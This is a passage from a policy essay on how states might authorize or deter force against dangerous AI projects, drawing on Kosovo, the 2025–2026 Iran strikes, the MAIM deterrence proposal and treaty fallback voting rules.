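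An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham reported in 2000 that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo had been "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression. But more than 800,000 Albanians fled or were driven out of Kosovo during the bombing, and NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

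The American lawyer Thomas Franck thought the law could accommodate such cases as exceptions. He compared them to the English trial of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder, but they served only six months. This upheld the rule against killing while allowing some mercy for people in a desperate position. On this view, a state that uses force without permission should admit that it needs an excuse, and other states should judge it by what it knew and how carefully it acted. A state that expects to be judged this way will hesitate unless its case is very strong.

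The argument against acting without authorization is that other governments then use the same excuse. In 2000 a summit of developing countries rejected the "so-called right" of humanitarian intervention as having no basis in the UN Charter. Vladimir Putin cited the bombing of Belgrade in his 2022 speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine. He would very likely have invaded anyway, so the precedent may have helped him justify the invasion more than it motivated him. Still, the governments that had bombed Belgrade then had to explain why the Charter forbade his invasion.

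Franck's scheme would fit a strike on an AI data centre badly. In 1999 the public could see the Kosovo refugees on television, but a bombed data centre would not show that the work done there had been dangerous. A government that hoped for leniency would need the fact-finder to confirm the danger before it attacked.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The attacks on Iran's nuclear program are the closest recent parallel, because their stated purpose was to stop a technology before anyone could use it. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran non-compliant. The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material that Iran had failed to explain, much of it linked to work done decades earlier. Israel began bombing the next day. The United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

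The Board's finding did not authorize any action, and the vote is very unlikely to have caused Israel's attack, which had been in preparation for months. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. But the timing let Iran accuse the agency of helping its enemies justify the attack. A body investigating AI development would face the same accusation if a state bombed a site the morning after a critical report, and the next suspect would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

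Israel argued that it had to act before Iran could build a bomb to use against it, and the United States said it was defending itself and Israel. Even lawyers who accept force against an imminent attack found these arguments hard to accept. The American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Security Council held emergency meetings during the war and adopted nothing.

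On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign. They again claimed self-defence, Russia and China called the strikes illegal, and the Council's meeting that day ended in deadlock, according to Nation Thailand's *UN Security Council split as US and Israel defend Iran strikes* (2026). Iran then fired missiles and drones at its neighbours. On 11 March the Council condemned those attacks by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026) notes that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire got four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026).

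The Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor in 1981, but its failure to do so this time is thin evidence that governments now tolerate preventive attacks. The United States was one of the attackers and would have vetoed any criticism. Members who abstained on the Russian draft may have distrusted Russia or been angrier about missiles falling on the Gulf. Russia and China blocked the Council too. AP's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* reports that in April they vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, although its sponsors had repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that the two countries would abstain.

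Estimates of what the 2025 strikes achieved vary. The Pentagon thought they had set Iran's nuclear program back by one to two years, while Grossi said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, so the fate of the stockpile was still unknown in September 2026. The governments that fought the first campaign evidently did not think it had settled the matter, since they went back to war eight months after the ceasefire.

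The missing uranium is like a copy of an AI model that an engineer carries out of a data centre. The strikes destroyed large, fixed equipment, but the uranium, which was small, portable and mattered most, became harder to find. Governments considering a strike on an AI project should expect to know less about the project afterwards, even if losing its chips held it back.

### Deterrence without permission

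Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how states might deter one another if they gave up on authorization altogether. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it might destroy them all. Rivals would see either prospect as a threat to their survival and would disable the project before it succeeded. Each government would know this and so would hold back from attempting such a project.

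A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM strikes first, at the AI project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They think the threat is credible because frontier data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. The victim need not know who sabotaged it, since the deterrent is the prospect of losing the project. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Few lawyers would accept that today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand what is at stake.

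Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a state had gone too far. MAIM's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. He also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives an example of a false alarm in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. If each side also expects the other to make such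 mistakes, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison is limited because crossing a line in AI research can be harder to detect than a blackout. METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed a research threshold.

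The threat may also be too weak. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a government that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success would be worth G, a sabotaged attempt would cost C more than never starting, and sabotage works with probability p. The threat deters only if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

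pC > (1 − p)G, or p > G / (G + C)

If the prize is worth twenty times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time. Abecassis doubts it would come close. He says Stuxnet, one of the most successful acts of sabotage on record, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them.

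If delaying a project is not enough, a saboteur has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a similar danger if AI projects become good at keeping out spies and hackers, because missiles would then be the only threat left. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough to let a rival government watch and sabotage the project.

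Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, propose the opposite approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience makes a first strike less tempting, but it also removes the vulnerability on which MAIM depends, so a country could not sensibly adopt both resilience and MAIM.

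Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to agree on graduated responses and ways to inspect each other, and they expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more willing to do so. This is plausible, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that they cannot tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear war. But this kind of deterrence would recreate the unilateralist's curse, because it would leave the decision to attack with whichever government was most alarmed.

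### Whether to name a fallback in advance

Barnett and Scher ask whether states should write such red lines into agreements. The same question applies to every option described here, since a treaty could specify what happens after a veto or leave it open.

In 2001 ICISS, the commission that devised the Responsibility to Protect, suggested that a case blocked in the Security Council go to the General Assembly, or to a regional organization that would seek the Council's approval afterwards. Buchanan and Keohane went further in 2004 and proposed that a coalition of democracies decide if the Council would not. A named fallback gives a permanent member a reason to bargain, because its veto no longer ends the matter. It also gives frightened governments an alternative to launching air strikes on their own.

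A government bent on attacking may treat the first vote as a formality. Before the Iraq war, Tony Blair said that he might disregard an "unreasonable" veto. His attorney general advised him that the law made no such distinction, and the draft resolution lacked the nine votes it would have needed even without a veto. A treaty that opened its fallback whenever the Council failed to act would have let Britain and the United States use that fallback despite lacking the votes.

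For the five honest governments in the earlier examples, all the protection against mistaken action comes from the rule that applies after the first vote fails. If any one of them may act once a vote requiring all five has failed, the group acts against 41 percent of harmless projects, the same as if it had never voted. If the failed vote leads to a second vote that needs three of the five, the figure is 0.9 percent. The first vote then adds nothing to the accuracy of the decision, because any proposal that wins five votes would also win three.

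A treaty could therefore allow the fallback only when the fact-finder had confirmed the violation and a specific proposal had won nine votes in the Council but been vetoed. Iraq in 2003 would have failed this test. So would the strikes on Iran, since nobody asked the Council to authorize them. Kosovo is harder to judge because NATO never put the question to the Council. Perversely, the rule would lead a suspect's allies to try to keep the vote below nine, perhaps by buying abstentions.

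The fallback should also allow milder measures than the one vetoed. If the Council could not agree on a strike, the Assembly might still recommend an embargo and a halt to cloud services. Under MIRI's draft, the steps before a ruling take at least 11 days, and an Assembly vote as quick as the one on Ukraine would take another five. That would leave five days for everything else at the mountain site, so governments would have to prepare the embargo in advance.

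Authorizing force is more difficult. Treaty members could agree to accept a two-thirds vote of the whole membership when the council is blocked, and their earlier consent would give that vote some legal weight against a fellow member. But no fallback in the treaty could authorize force against a state that never joined. The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft avoid the problem of a blocked council by letting each member act without waiting for the council, which makes this last resort available from the start.

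The treaty would be safer if it named the collective fallbacks and did not authorize unilateral action. A government convinced that a training run was about to kill everyone would probably attack even without the treaty's permission, and a state hiding such a project would know that. The treaty could still set the terms for judging the attacker afterwards, as the court Franck describes judged the sailors. It could require the attacking government to give its evidence to the fact-finder, show that cutting the power would not have been enough, and pay for the damage if the building was in fact a weather centre.
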